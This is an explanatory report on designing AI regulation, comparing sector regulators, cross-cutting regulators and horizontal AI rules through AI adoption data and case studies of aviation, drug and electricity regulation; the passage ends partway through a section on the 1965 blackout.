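# Sector-Bounded Hazards and General-Purpose Technology Risk in the Design of AI Regulation

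## What are sector-bounded hazards, general-purpose technologies and gradual risks?

Public bodies regulate a dangerous technology by setting conditions on it, checking that firms meet them, and stepping in when people are harmed. Often one specialised body does most of this. An aviation authority certifies each aircraft design before it carries passengers, and a medicines agency licenses each drug before pharmacies sell it. No single body has ever been responsible for all the effects of electricity or the internet, which spread into homes, factories, hospitals and banks. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now entering many of the same places, and many of the regulators that deal with it are each responsible for one industry. Lawmakers have to decide whether to leave AI to those regulators or to write rules, and perhaps create a regulator, specifically for AI.

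A *sector-bounded hazard* is a danger that arises mainly within one industry or product class, such as the stomach bleeding that some painkillers cause. The drug and its maker are identifiable, the harm falls on people who took the drug, and their doctors can report the bleeding to the agency that licensed it.

A *general-purpose technology* is one that people use across most of the economy, that keeps improving, and that leads to further inventions in the fields that use it. Electricity is the usual example, since it powers kettles, hospital ventilators and steelworks.

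A *gradual risk* is a risk of serious harm that builds up through many small changes rather than one event. Antibiotic resistance is an example. Each course of antibiotics, whether given to people or livestock, favours the bacteria that can survive it. Hardly any single course does visible damage, and many save lives, but over decades the drugs stop working.

"Sector-bounded" describes where a danger arises, "general-purpose" how widely people use a technology, and "gradual" how a harm grows over time. The terms can therefore overlap. A general-purpose technology can produce sector-bounded hazards and gradual risks at the same time, and a gradual risk can develop entirely within one industry.

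### How far AI is a general-purpose technology

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the idea its standard form in *General Purpose Technologies* (1995), which identifies three features. The technology is pervasive, meaning that most sectors use it. It has room to improve long after it first appears. It also leads the firms that adopt it to make complementary inventions, which raise demand for better versions of the original technology. *AI and the Economy* (2026) takes AI to have all three features, though the evidence is much better for some than for others.

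Pervasiveness is the easiest to measure. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 14,000 US workers in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026 about generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request. They used a government database to find the ten most important tasks in each worker's occupation, then asked which of them the worker performed and which AI regularly helped with. They call the result "widespread but shallow". Their column of the same title for Equitable Growth (2026) reports that at least a fifth of workers use AI on the job in more than 80% of occupations, but at least half do in only 40% of occupations. Fewer than 3% of individual tasks have adoption rates above one half, and none exceeds 70%. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* put the share of all US working hours spent using generative AI at 5.3%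 in August 2026.

Estimates of how many firms use AI vary more widely. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 19.8% of US businesses in early May 2026 had used AI in the previous two weeks. The share was 39.7% in the information sector, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and about 14% in retail. The national figure had reached 25.0% by 1 November, according to a table of the bureau's survey data in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by the consultancy Kent Applied. But *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that 69% of firms use AI.

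Firm size probably accounts for part of the gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of US firms used AI, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. The survey's wording also matters. Until November 2025, the bureau asked only about AI use "in producing goods or services", and about 12% of the largest firms said yes. It then asked about use in "any of its business functions", and by February 2026 about 30% said yes. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison warns against reading this jump as growth.

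Chatbot logs are a third kind of evidence, but they are weaker for this purpose. The AI company Anthropic reported that the share of jobs in which people used its model Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks rose from 36% to 49%. However, logs seldom record the user's occupation. Bick and colleagues also point out that software that sorts chats by task tends to put them in generic categories. For example, it classed more than 15% of one company's chats as editing documents, a task that the government database assigns to the occupations of only 2.4% of workers.

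On the second mark, improvement, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that several gaps in which researchers had found people ahead of AI in 2023 and 2024 narrowed or closed while the review was still in progress. Of the three marks, complementary inventions has the thinnest evidence. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) found that programmers with generative AI experimented more with new software libraries (ready-made blocks of code) and combined them in ways that were new to the whole field, but this evidence comes from a single industry, the one closest to AI. Nine in ten of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed reported no effect from AI on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. Economists expect slow returns from a young general-purpose technology because firms need time to reorganise around it, so this result neither supports the view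 that AI is one nor counts heavily against it.

For regulation, the breadth of AI's uses matters more than their depth, and there is a good case that AI is broad. One technical reason is the *general-purpose AI model*, which can perform many different tasks and which firms can build into many different products. The pattern of use also suggests breadth, though adoption is uneven. It is near or above 80% among programmers, public relations specialists, personal financial advisers and chief executives, but 10.4% among licensed practical nurses, and workers reported no AI use for driving trucks. Bick and colleagues suggest that responsibility and liability may hold AI back in work that involves care or safety. If they are right, existing rules already slow AI down in some of the places where safety regulators are strongest, and a good deal of its use is in office work that no safety regulator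 licenses.

### Three ways to regulate

A *sector regulator* is a public body with legal powers over one industry or product class, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration. A *cross-cutting regulator* is responsible for one kind of harm in every industry. For example, the US Environmental Protection Agency covers pollution, and a data protection authority covers the misuse of personal data. *Horizontal AI regulation* is a set of rules for AI itself, whatever industry uses it. The best-known example is the EU AI Act.

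A country can regulate by sector, by issue across the whole economy, and by technology at the same time. In South Korea, the Ministry of Food and Drug Safety approves medicines and medical devices, the Personal Information Protection Commission regulates the use of personal data across the economy, and a general AI law has applied since January 2026. One product can come under all three. For example, software that analyses hospital scans is a medical device, processes patients' data and uses AI.

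The word "horizontal" describes the rules, not who enforces them. A parliament can pass a single AI law and have its existing sector regulators enforce it, so it often doesn't have to choose between sector regulators and horizontal rules. The main disagreement is about what, if anything, sector regulators cannot do no matter how well they work.

### The argument against relying on sector regulators

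The case that they cannot do enough runs as follows.

1. People use AI in nearly every domain of work and life.
2. Its gradual harms fall across those domains, a little in each.
3. A sector regulator acts only on what lies in its domain and crosses its threshold for action.
4. Therefore no set of sector regulators, however diligent, controls the total.

Suppose that ten sectors each carry 4 units of some harm, that each sector's regulator steps in at 5, and that society as a whole can bear 30. Every regulator reads its own figures correctly and does what its law requires, so none steps in, even though the total harm of 40 is more than society can bear.

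Let hᵢ be the harm in sector i and tᵢ the level at which that sector's regulator steps in. Diligent regulators keep hᵢ at or below tᵢ in every sector, so total harm is at most the sum of the tᵢ. This protects society only if that sum is below the total harm society can bear, and regulators who set their thresholds separately have no reason to ensure that it is. The problem is worse if some harm comes from an activity that no regulator covers, because that part of the total has no limit. It is worse still if harms in different sectors amplify each other, because total harm then exceeds the sum of the hᵢ.

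The same arithmetic shows a weakness in the argument. If each regulator had stepped in at 3 units, the total could never have passed 30, and the sector regulators would have kept society safe without anyone adding up the figures. The conclusion therefore depends on an unstated premise, that thresholds are too high or too poorly coordinated to keep the total at a safe level. Whether that is true of AI is an empirical question, and the answer will differ between harms.

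The stated premises also differ in how well they are supported. The surveys support the first, at least for paid work in the United States. Premise 3 is a claim about law that can be checked regulator by regulator. The argument depends most on premise 2, which has the least evidence so far. The surveys measure use, and a technology can be used in every occupation without doing slow damage in any of them. Shallow adoption keeps total damage down today, but it is also the pattern in which each regulator would find too little in its own field to act on.

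Even if all the premises hold, many of AI's hazards may still be confined to a single sector. If software misreads a scan and a surgeon removes a healthy kidney, a medical regulator can investigate the product as it would any other device, whether or not similar software also writes advertisements.

The failure of sector regulators does not prove that a single AI regulator would succeed. It might have all the powers it wanted over the companies that build models and still be unable to observe the classrooms and offices where a slow harm was growing. The remedy could equally be a cross-cutting regulator responsible for that one harm from any source, much as pollution agencies regulate smoke whether or not a general-purpose technology produced it.

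An uncontrolled harm need not become a catastrophe. It may level off, people may adapt to it, or it may remain a nuisance that nobody thinks justifies a new agency. Some papers, including *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025), forecast far worse outcomes, but those forecasts depend on further premises about how harms interact and whether societies can recover.

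### Structural and remediable failure

Regulators often fail for ordinary reasons, such as too few inspectors, old computers or timid managers. The argument here concerns *structural insufficiency*, a failure of oversight that more money, staff or diligence within existing legal remits would not cure. To tell the two apart, suppose a regulator had twice the budget and able, energetic people in every post, but the same legal powers. The failure is structural if the harm would still continue, and remediable if it would come under control.

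Antibiotics show the difference between a regulator that lacks staff and one that lacks authority. In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) licenses medicines for people, and the Veterinary Medicines Directorate licenses those for animals. If contaminated antibiotic tablets reached British pharmacies because the MHRA had too few inspectors to visit the factory, hiring more would fix the problem. But more inspectors would not give the MHRA authority over what vets prescribe for pigs, however much antibiotic resistance those prescriptions caused.

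A legislature can fix a structural problem by widening a regulator's remit, creating a new body, or ordering existing ones to work to a common target. The term "structural" covers only some of what people call a *regulatory gap*, a harmful activity over which no regulator has, or uses, effective power. A change of management may close the gap if a regulator has the power but doesn't use it, but only new law will close it if no regulator has the power.

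### The four conditions of control

Judging whether anyone controls a harm requires a standard that applies equally to sector, cross-cutting and AI regulators. Control requires a body that has legal power over the activity, can observe the harm, can change its cause, and is accountable for the total harm. Each condition can fail in a way that is either fixable or structural.

| Condition | A failure that money, staff or diligence would cure | A structural failure |
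|---|---|---|
| Legal power over the activity | The regulator has the power and seldom uses it | The law does not cover the activity |
| Ability to observe the harm | Reports arrive and nobody has time to read them | Nobody has to report, or the harm appears only when someone combines records from several sectors |
| Ability to change the cause | The regulator lacks engineers who could specify a repair | The cause lies with a firm outside its remit, such as the developer of a model that a hospital bought |
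| Responsibility for the total | An office has the duty to track the total and neglects it | No body's duties include the total |

The conditions are separate, and meeting three is not enough. A hospital regulator may learn that an AI model gives poor advice and forbid hospitals to use it. This meets the first two conditions within the regulator's own field, but the developer may keep selling the same model to schools and insurers. A national statistics office may measure a harm across the economy but have no power over anyone who causes it.

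The argument from AI's generality puts the fourth condition in doubt. Several agencies can share the work of answering for the total harm. The British government's national action plan on antibiotic resistance, for example, covers both people and animals, although two agencies still license the drugs. Several bodies can meet the conditions between them, provided that somebody has the duty to add up the harm and that the others can be obliged to act on the result. If they can't be, the body responsible for the total can do little more than publish it.

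## How do aviation and drug regulators control a hazard within one domain?

Aviation and medicines are the industries where a single regulator comes closest to meeting all four conditions of control. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) each require the manufacturer to show that a product should be approved before the public uses it. They then monitor the product in use and can order changes. Both systems took decades to build, largely in response to disasters. People who call for an "FDA for AI" usually want a system like the one for drugs.

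### How an airliner enters service

A new airliner needs three approvals. A *type certificate* covers the design, a *production certificate* covers the factory, and an *airworthiness certificate* covers the individual aircraft.

The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the route to the type and production certificates into seven phases. The manufacturer begins by describing the aircraft to the FAA and applying for both certificates. The FAA then decides the "certification basis", the rules the design must meet. If existing rules do not cover a feature of the design, the agency writes special conditions for it, so it can often deal with new technology without waiting for a new law. The manufacturer plans which tests, calculations or simulations will show that the design complies with each rule, and FAA staff check that the method is sound. Engineers then test the aircraft on the ground and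 in flight, while the FAA inspects prototypes. The FAA issues the type certificate once the design meets the whole certification basis.

The production certificate allows the manufacturer to build copies of the approved design. The FAA audits the factory's quality system before granting it. The audit matters because the holder can then get an airworthiness certificate for each new aircraft "without further showing", according to the FAA's *Production Certificates*. According to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, an airworthiness approval certifies that an aircraft conforms to its approved design and is in a condition for safe operation. An airline that neglects maintenance can therefore lose the right to fly an aircraft even if its design is not in question.

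Once the aircraft is in service, manufacturers and airlines must report certain failures to the FAA. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers can also report their own mistakes in confidence to a system run by NASA, and the FAA generally does not penalise honest errors that are reported promptly. If an aircraft crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates. It is independent of the FAA, which matters because the FAA's own decisions may be among the causes. The NTSB can only recommend changes, but the FAA can make them compulsory by issuing an *airworthiness directive*, which can require every operator of a model to inspect it, repair it or stop flying it.

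Safety reports help only if somebody acts on them. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport. The NTSB then found that, since October 2021, aeroplanes and helicopters there had come within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically more than 15,000 times. The FAA had access to the data but had not moved the helicopter route.

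Other countries vary widely in how well they investigate accidents. IATA (2026), the airline trade association, found that governments had completed only 63% of reports on accidents between 2019 and 2023 in line with their treaty obligations. The share was 78% in North America and 19% in Africa.

### One failure in a billion flight hours

FAA engineers judge a possible failure by how much harm it would do. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sets a rough upper limit on the probability of each type of failure per hour of flight:

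| Severity | Example of the effect | Upper limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Significantly more work for the crew, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

A single fault must also never cause a catastrophic failure. Manufacturers normally cannot avoid this rule by arguing that the fault is very unlikely.

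The figure of one in a billion dates from the 1960s, when British officials were certifying Concorde. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. System faults of every kind together should therefore cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Checking that total directly would have meant analysing every hazard at once, so the officials assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share:

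10⁻⁶ × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

The British officials started from a tolerable total and divided it up, which they could do because one authority was responsible for the whole aircraft. In the ten-sector example, by contrast, each regulator set its own threshold.

The calculation also requires failures to be independent. Suppose two flight computers each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are unrelated, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 10 billion, well within the target. But suppose that one in fifty of those failures comes from a power supply that both computers share. Both then fail together about once in 5 million hours, which is 200 times the permitted rate. When several systems fail at once because they share a faulty component, engineers call it a *common-cause failure*, and the FAA expects manufacturers to look for it specifically.

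The one-in-a-billion figure applies to each catastrophic failure separately, and the FAA states that it is not a target for the accident rate. Accidents also involve weather, runways, pilots and maintenance. IATA counted 51 accidents on 38.7 million flights worldwide in 2025, or 1.32 per million flights. This rate was lower than the 1.42 recorded in 2024 but slightly higher than the five-year average of 1.27. Eight accidents were fatal, killing 394 people on board, 241 of them on one Air India flight.

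Crashes are so rare that one year's figures are not very informative. Over a longer period, the rate of fatal airline accidents fell from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025. These figures do not isolate the effect of regulation, because engines, navigation and training also improved. But the people responsible for aviation safety have an agreed measure of whether it is improving.

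### How a drug reaches patients

A drug company needs the FDA's permission before it tests a new drug on people. The FDA's *Step 3: Clinical Research* describes the application, which contains the results of animal studies, details of how the company makes the drug, and a plan for the trial. The FDA has 30 days to review it. The agency can impose a "clinical hold", which stops or delays the trial, if, for example, the risk to volunteers is unreasonable or the investigators are not qualified.

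Trials normally have three phases. Phase 1 gives the drug to between 20 and 100 people to find out what doses the body tolerates. Phase 2 gives it to up to several hundred patients, mostly to look for signs of benefit and for side effects. Phase 3 involves 300 to 3,000 patients, lasts one to four years, and tests whether the drug works. The company usually needs two large controlled trials before it applies to sell the drug.

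Most drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives success rates for 2014 to 2023 from Citeline, a company that tracks drug trials. The rates were 47% in Phase 1, 28% in Phase 2 and 55% in Phase 3, and 92% of drugs submitted for approval eventually reached the market. Multiplying these rates gives a drug entering Phase 1 a 6.7% chance of being sold. Success rates across the industry were the same in 2025 as in 2024, according to *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026). IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) reports that the median time from the first human trial to the end of development had reached ten years.

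Companies themselves abandon most of the drugs that fail, because trial results are disappointing or a rival has a better drug, so the 6.7% figure is not the FDA's pass rate. But companies would have much less reason to run such trials, or to stop after a bad result, if they could sell the drug without them.

The FDA approves a drug together with its label, which lists the conditions the drug treats, the dose and the known risks. The company may advertise the drug only for those conditions, but doctors may prescribe it for others because the FDA does not regulate the practice of medicine. A product's *intended use*, the purpose for which its maker offers it, therefore shapes both the trials and the limits of the regulator's power. Intended use is much harder to define for an AI model that can do many things.

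Even a large trial misses rare side effects. If a drug harms one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has only about a one-in-four chance of including even one case, and one case would probably not be enough to identify the drug as the cause. Companies therefore have to report serious side effects after approval, and doctors and patients can report them too. The FDA can respond by strengthening the drug's warning or withdrawing its approval. This monitoring is often weaker than the review before approval. *New rules?* (Smakman and Davies, 2024), an Ada Lovelace Institute study of British medicines, finance and climate regulation, found that monitoring after products reach the market had not worked particularly well in some sectors, though better resources could improve it.

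### The disasters behind the drug laws

Until 1938, American companies could sell a new medicine without testing whether it was poisonous. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how the law changed. In 1937, the S.E. Massengill Company wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug that patients had taken safely as tablets and powder, so its chief chemist dissolved it in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and smell, and sent out 633 shipments.

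The first shipments went out in early September. By 11 October, doctors in Tulsa had reported deaths to the American Medical Association, whose laboratory identified the poison. Almost all of the FDA's 239 inspectors and chemists searched for the rest of the drug by checking sales slips and questioning the company's 200 salesmen. They and local officials recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons. The remainder killed more than 100 people, many of them children with sore throats.

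The FDA could seize the drug only because the company had mislabelled it. The name "elixir" implied that the mixture contained alcohol, but it contained none. Had Massengill called it a "solution", the agency would have had no legal power to recover it. The failure was structural, because more inspectors would not have given the FDA that power.

The deaths led Congress to pass a reform bill that had been before it for five years, according to *Part II* of the FDA's history of its laws. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* describes how the FDA, which had mainly been a policing agency that confiscated bad products, increasingly became one that evaluated new ones.

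A serious weakness of the 1938 law was that a company could sell its drug if the FDA failed to object within 60 days. In 1960 the agency gave a new medical officer, Frances Kelsey, an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in dozens of countries. The FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* says Kelsey refused to approve it, despite constant pressure from the manufacturer, because the evidence of safety was inadequate. About a year later, researchers in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe limb malformations, which eventually affected thousands of babies. The company had already given the drug to 1,200 American doctors, and the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* (2012) reports that investigators tied deformities in 17 American babies to it.

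Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments in October 1962. They required companies to get FDA approval before selling a drug, prove through well-controlled studies that it works, and report serious side effects afterwards. The effectiveness requirement had little to do with thalidomide, because the drug's danger was a safety question, which Kelsey could already examine under the old law. Senator Estes Kefauver had begun by investigating drug prices and misleading advertisements, and the thalidomide scandal gave him the votes for a broader reform.

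Both disasters gave legislators good evidence of harm. Sulfanilamide killed people within weeks of the first shipments. Thalidomide's harm took longer to expose, but the malformations were normally so rare that a cluster of them was unlikely to be chance.

### Why a single domain helps

An aircraft or a drug is a defined product with a stated use, so a regulator can specify in advance how to test it. Engineers know roughly how high, fast and far an airliner will fly. Doctors running a trial know which disease the drug should treat and can choose patients who have it. A firm that substantially changes the product has to return to the regulator.

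Approval at a single point gives the regulator leverage because the company cannot sell its product until the agency agrees. This puts the burden of proof on the company, which knows the product best and has the money to test it. A regulator that acts only after a product is on sale has to collect the evidence itself, usually while customers and employees are coming to depend on the product.

The outcomes are also measurable. People seldom disagree about whether an aircraft crashed, even if they disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Investigators can usually trace a failure to a cause because aircraft carry flight recorders and medicines come from known factories.

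Harm is harder to trace to a product that makes a common illness slightly more common. The painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks, but many of its older users might have had one anyway, so no doctor could tell from a single patient that the drug was responsible. It took trials comparing large groups to reveal the danger, and its manufacturer, Merck, withdrew Vioxx in 2004 after five years on the market. Even within a single domain, regulators lose some of their advantage as harms become harder to notice.

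### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA first certified the Boeing 737 in the 1960s. The MAX was its twelfth derivative, and Boeing needed only an amendment to the existing type certificate, which the FAA granted in March 2017, according to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). Larger engines had changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down automatically. The committee's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020) notes that Boeing originally intended MCAS only for steep turns at high speed but extended it to low-speed flight during development.

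MCAS took its readings from one sensor on the outside of the aircraft. If that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it. The rule against catastrophic single faults should have prevented this, but Boeing had classed an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", a category with much weaker requirements than "catastrophic". It did so because its engineers optimistically assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds.

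A Lion Air MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157.

The FAA had delegated much of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing. Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, a manufacturer's employees check compliance on the FAA's behalf. Delegation makes sense because the agency could hardly employ enough engineers to examine every part of every aircraft, and the manufacturer's staff know the design. But these employees work for a company that wants its aircraft approved on schedule. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists this "conflicted representation" among the five main factors the committee identified, along with production pressure and Boeing's influence over the FAA's oversight.

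The Department of Transportation's inspector general found in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021) that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but the FAA had still significantly misunderstood MCAS. The inspector general also found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments until after the Lion Air crash. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 47 staff, including 25 engineers and technical project managers, according to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight*.

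The FAA was also slow to learn from the first crash. It told airlines to add a procedure to their flight manuals and let the MAX keep flying, although it estimated in December 2018 that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. An FAA report found that Boeing's information was too unclear for an independent reviewer to fully understand MCAS. Managers were still reviewing that report when the Ethiopian aircraft crashed. China and the European Union grounded the MAX before the United States did.

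The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after ordering changes such as making MCAS compare two sensors. Congress tightened certification law the next month, and the FAA's 2024 guidance on system design puts more emphasis on documenting how systems fail and how quickly pilots respond. It is less certain whether oversight of Boeing improved enough. AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) reported that the inspector general found it "not clear" that the FAA could identify future problems in Boeing's delegated unit. In January 2024 a panel blew off a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had not refitted its bolts. The FAA then capped Boeing's MAX production at 38 aircraft a month, a power that few regulators in other industries have used.

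### OxyContin

In December 1995 the FDA approved Purdue Pharma's painkiller OxyContin. Its active ingredient, oxycodone, belongs to the opioids, a class of drugs that includes morphine and heroin, and doctors had prescribed it for decades. The new tablet released oxycodone over 12 hours, so it contained a larger dose. The main trial behind the approval lasted two weeks, although many patients would take the drug for years.

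The FDA allowed Purdue to say on OxyContin's label that slow absorption was believed to make the drug less open to abuse, though no trial had tested this. People found they could crush the tablets and get the whole dose at once.

Purdue's sales representatives told doctors that fewer than 1% of patients would become addicted and urged them to prescribe the drug for ordinary long-term conditions such as back pain. Sales grew from $48 million in 1996 to about $1.1 billion in 2000. In 2001 the FDA strengthened the warnings and removed the sentence about abuse. A Purdue company pleaded guilty in 2007 to misleading doctors and patients about the risk of addiction. In 2010 Purdue introduced a tablet that was harder to crush, and some users switched to heroin.

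Deaths from overdoses involving prescription opioids rose from about 3,400 in 1999 to about 17,000 in 2017. Opioids of all kinds killed roughly 800,000 Americans between 1999 and 2023, with illegally made fentanyl causing an increasing share of the deaths. OxyContin was one of several causes. Other companies sold similar drugs, and wholesalers, pharmacies and doctors supplied them carelessly or worse. Abby Alpert and colleagues found good evidence that OxyContin's marketing contributed to the deaths. Five states required extra paperwork to prescribe drugs of this kind, so Purdue promoted OxyContin less there, and overdose deaths in those states grew much more slowly after 1996.

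Every part of this happened within the pharmaceutical sector, under perhaps the strongest product regulator in the world. Although the product had a name, a label and a manufacturer, officials took years to recognise the scale of the harm. Each prescription was legal, and many relieved pain. Side-effect reporting works best when a doctor sees a patient get worse after taking a drug, but these deaths were scattered, and the person who died was often not the patient who had been prescribed the tablets.

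### The four conditions in each regime

| Condition | Aircraft | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power over the activity | The FAA controls design, manufacture and operation | The FDA controls testing, sale and promotion; states license the doctors who prescribe |
| Ability to observe the harm | Crashes are obvious, and near misses leave records | Trials and reports reveal many harms to patients, but addiction and resale are harder to see |
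| Ability to change the cause | Directives bind every operator in the country | The FDA can withdraw a drug, but it could not order most label changes until a 2007 law |
| Responsibility for the total | The FAA answers for the safety of the whole system | The FDA judges drugs one at a time; several agencies shared responsibility for opioids |

The 737 MAX was largely a failure that a better-run FAA could have avoided with the powers it already had. The agency could have examined MCAS itself, questioned Boeing's assumption about pilots and grounded the aircraft after the first crash. But a regulator that relies on its industry for expertise will always find it difficult to act so independently, and legislators can make it harder. Smakman and Davies found that giving regulators a secondary duty to promote innovation or competitiveness can compromise safety without much benefit to the public.

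In the case of OxyContin, the FDA already had the power to refuse an untested claim on a label and to ask for longer trials. In 2017 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, urged the agency to weigh the harm that opioids do to people other than the patient. The committee addressed that advice to the FDA itself, which suggests that part of the problem lay in how the agency used its powers.

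Other parts were structural. Even with more staff, the FDA could not have disciplined a doctor who ran a "pill mill", a clinic that sold prescriptions to almost anyone, because that power belonged to state medical boards and the police. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) could limit the total supply, since it sets an annual ceiling on how much oxycodone companies may make, but it raised that ceiling by about 400% between 2002 and 2013. The law required the DEA to allow enough for the country's medical needs, and the agency estimated those needs largely from sales and prescriptions, so the ceiling rose with the demand that marketing had helped to create. The DEA began to cut the ceiling in 2017, which shows that it had some discretion all along. Congress first required the agency in 2018 to estimate how much of the drug reached people without a prescription, and to reduce the ceiling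 accordingly.

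## Who regulated the dangers of electricity?

Electricity has had rules almost from the start, but it has never had an equivalent of the FAA or the FDA. In the United States, the rules came from insurers, a testing laboratory, city inspectors, state commissions and several federal agencies. Most of these bodies dealt with one type of danger, such as fire, overcharging or smoke, in whatever industry it arose.

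### Fire and electric shock

Badly installed wiring started fires, and by 1881 one insurer had counted 23 of them in 65 New England textile mills. Insurers had to pay for the damage, so they acted before most governments did. In 1882, the National Board of Fire Underwriters adopted the wiring rules of New York's insurers, according to Mike Holt Enterprises, a company that trains electricians. A mill owner who ignored such rules could find it hard to insure the mill.

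Other groups wrote their own rules, and by 1895 the country had five conflicting codes. Insurers, engineers, architects and electrical companies met in 1896 to agree on one. They sent a draft to 1,200 people in the United States and Europe, according to the trade magazine *Electrical Contractor*, and the result was the National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code* of 1897. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, took over the code in 1911 and now revises it every three years. The code is a model that becomes law only when a state or city adopts it. Local inspectors then check that new wiring complies.

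The lamps, switches and appliances that people connected to the wiring also needed testing. Underwriters Laboratories, founded in 1894, tests products against published standards and lets manufacturers put its mark on those that pass. UL Research Institutes' *Our History* traces the laboratory to the work of William Henry Merrill, a young engineer who inspected electrical installations at the 1893 world's fair in Chicago. Congress later added two federal agencies, one for workplace safety in 1970 and one for consumer products in 1972. Neither is specific to electricity, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) deals with dangerous toasters and dangerous cots under the same law.

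Deaths from electric shock in the United States have fallen sharply. *Ground Fault Circuit Interrupters*, published by ESFI, a charity that promotes electrical safety, gives an average of 1,101 electrocutions a year between 1971 and 1980, and 249 a year between 2011 and 2023. The risk per person fell by about 85%.

The charity gives much of the credit to the ground fault circuit interrupter, which compares the current flowing out to an appliance with the current coming back. If some current is missing, it may be passing through a person, so the device cuts the power within a fraction of a second. The National Electrical Code required it for outdoor sockets in 1971, bathrooms in 1975 and kitchens in 1987. Each requirement applied mainly to new wiring, so older homes got the protection slowly.

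ESFI's estimate that electrocutions would be 603% higher without these devices is hard to believe, because it would put the death rate above that of the 1970s and imply that better-insulated tools, workplace rules and improved resuscitation contributed nothing to the decline. Deaths involving consumer products fell from 491 a year to 41, which accounts for only about half of the total decline. CPSC's *Ground-Fault Circuit-Interrupters (GFCIs)* (2008) says more cautiously that the devices "contributed significantly".

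No single agency was responsible for preventing all these deaths. Hanway and Siddiqui (2017), in *Electrocutions Associated with Consumer Products*, estimated that only 18% of the electrocutions in the CPSC's records for 2004 to 2013 were within its remit. The rest included deaths at work and deaths from touching power lines or installed wiring. Total electrocutions still fell from 387 in 2004 to 257 in 2013, although consumer-product deaths showed no clear trend.

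### Monopoly

State commissions, not fire codes, regulated electricity prices. Two companies that run wires down the same street both have to pay for poles and cables, so one large company can usually supply a town more cheaply than several small ones. Without competitors, that company can overcharge its customers. Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's largest electricity company, called for state regulation in 1898, partly because state officials looked easier to deal with than city politicians. New York and Wisconsin gave state commissions power over electricity companies in 1907, and most states had followed by 1920. A commission typically protected a company from competitors in its area and in return required it to serve everyone there at prices the commission approved.

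The commissions' power stopped at the state border. In 1927, the Supreme Court ruled that Rhode Island could not set the price at which a Rhode Island company sold electricity to a distributor in Attleboro, Massachusetts. Massachusetts could not set it either. This gap came from the limits of state authority, so hiring more commission staff would not have helped. Congress closed it with the Federal Power Act of 1935, which put interstate transmission and wholesale sales under a federal commission, now the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC).

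### Blackouts

By the 1960s, power companies had connected their networks so that a company short of power could draw on its neighbours. The connections made small failures less common but allowed large ones to spread.

Suppose three power lines run between two cities and each can safely carry 100 units of power. If each carries 80, every line is within its limit. But if one fails, its 80 units shift at once to the other two, which then carry 120 each, overload and disconnect. To survive the loss of any one line, the three must together carry no more than 200 units, the limit for two lines, or about 67 each. An engineer who can see only one line cannot tell whether 80 is safe. A *systemic risk* is the danger that trouble will spread through a whole system's connections.

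On 9 November 1965, a relay designed to disconnect an overloaded line cut off one of five lines running from a hydroelectric station near Niagara Falls towards Toronto. Engineers had set the relay for lower flows than the line had come to carry. The other four lines disconnected within seconds, the power surged into New York State, and about 30 million people lost electricity, some for 13 hours. Most of the equipment that shut down did so because its owners had designed it to protect itself.

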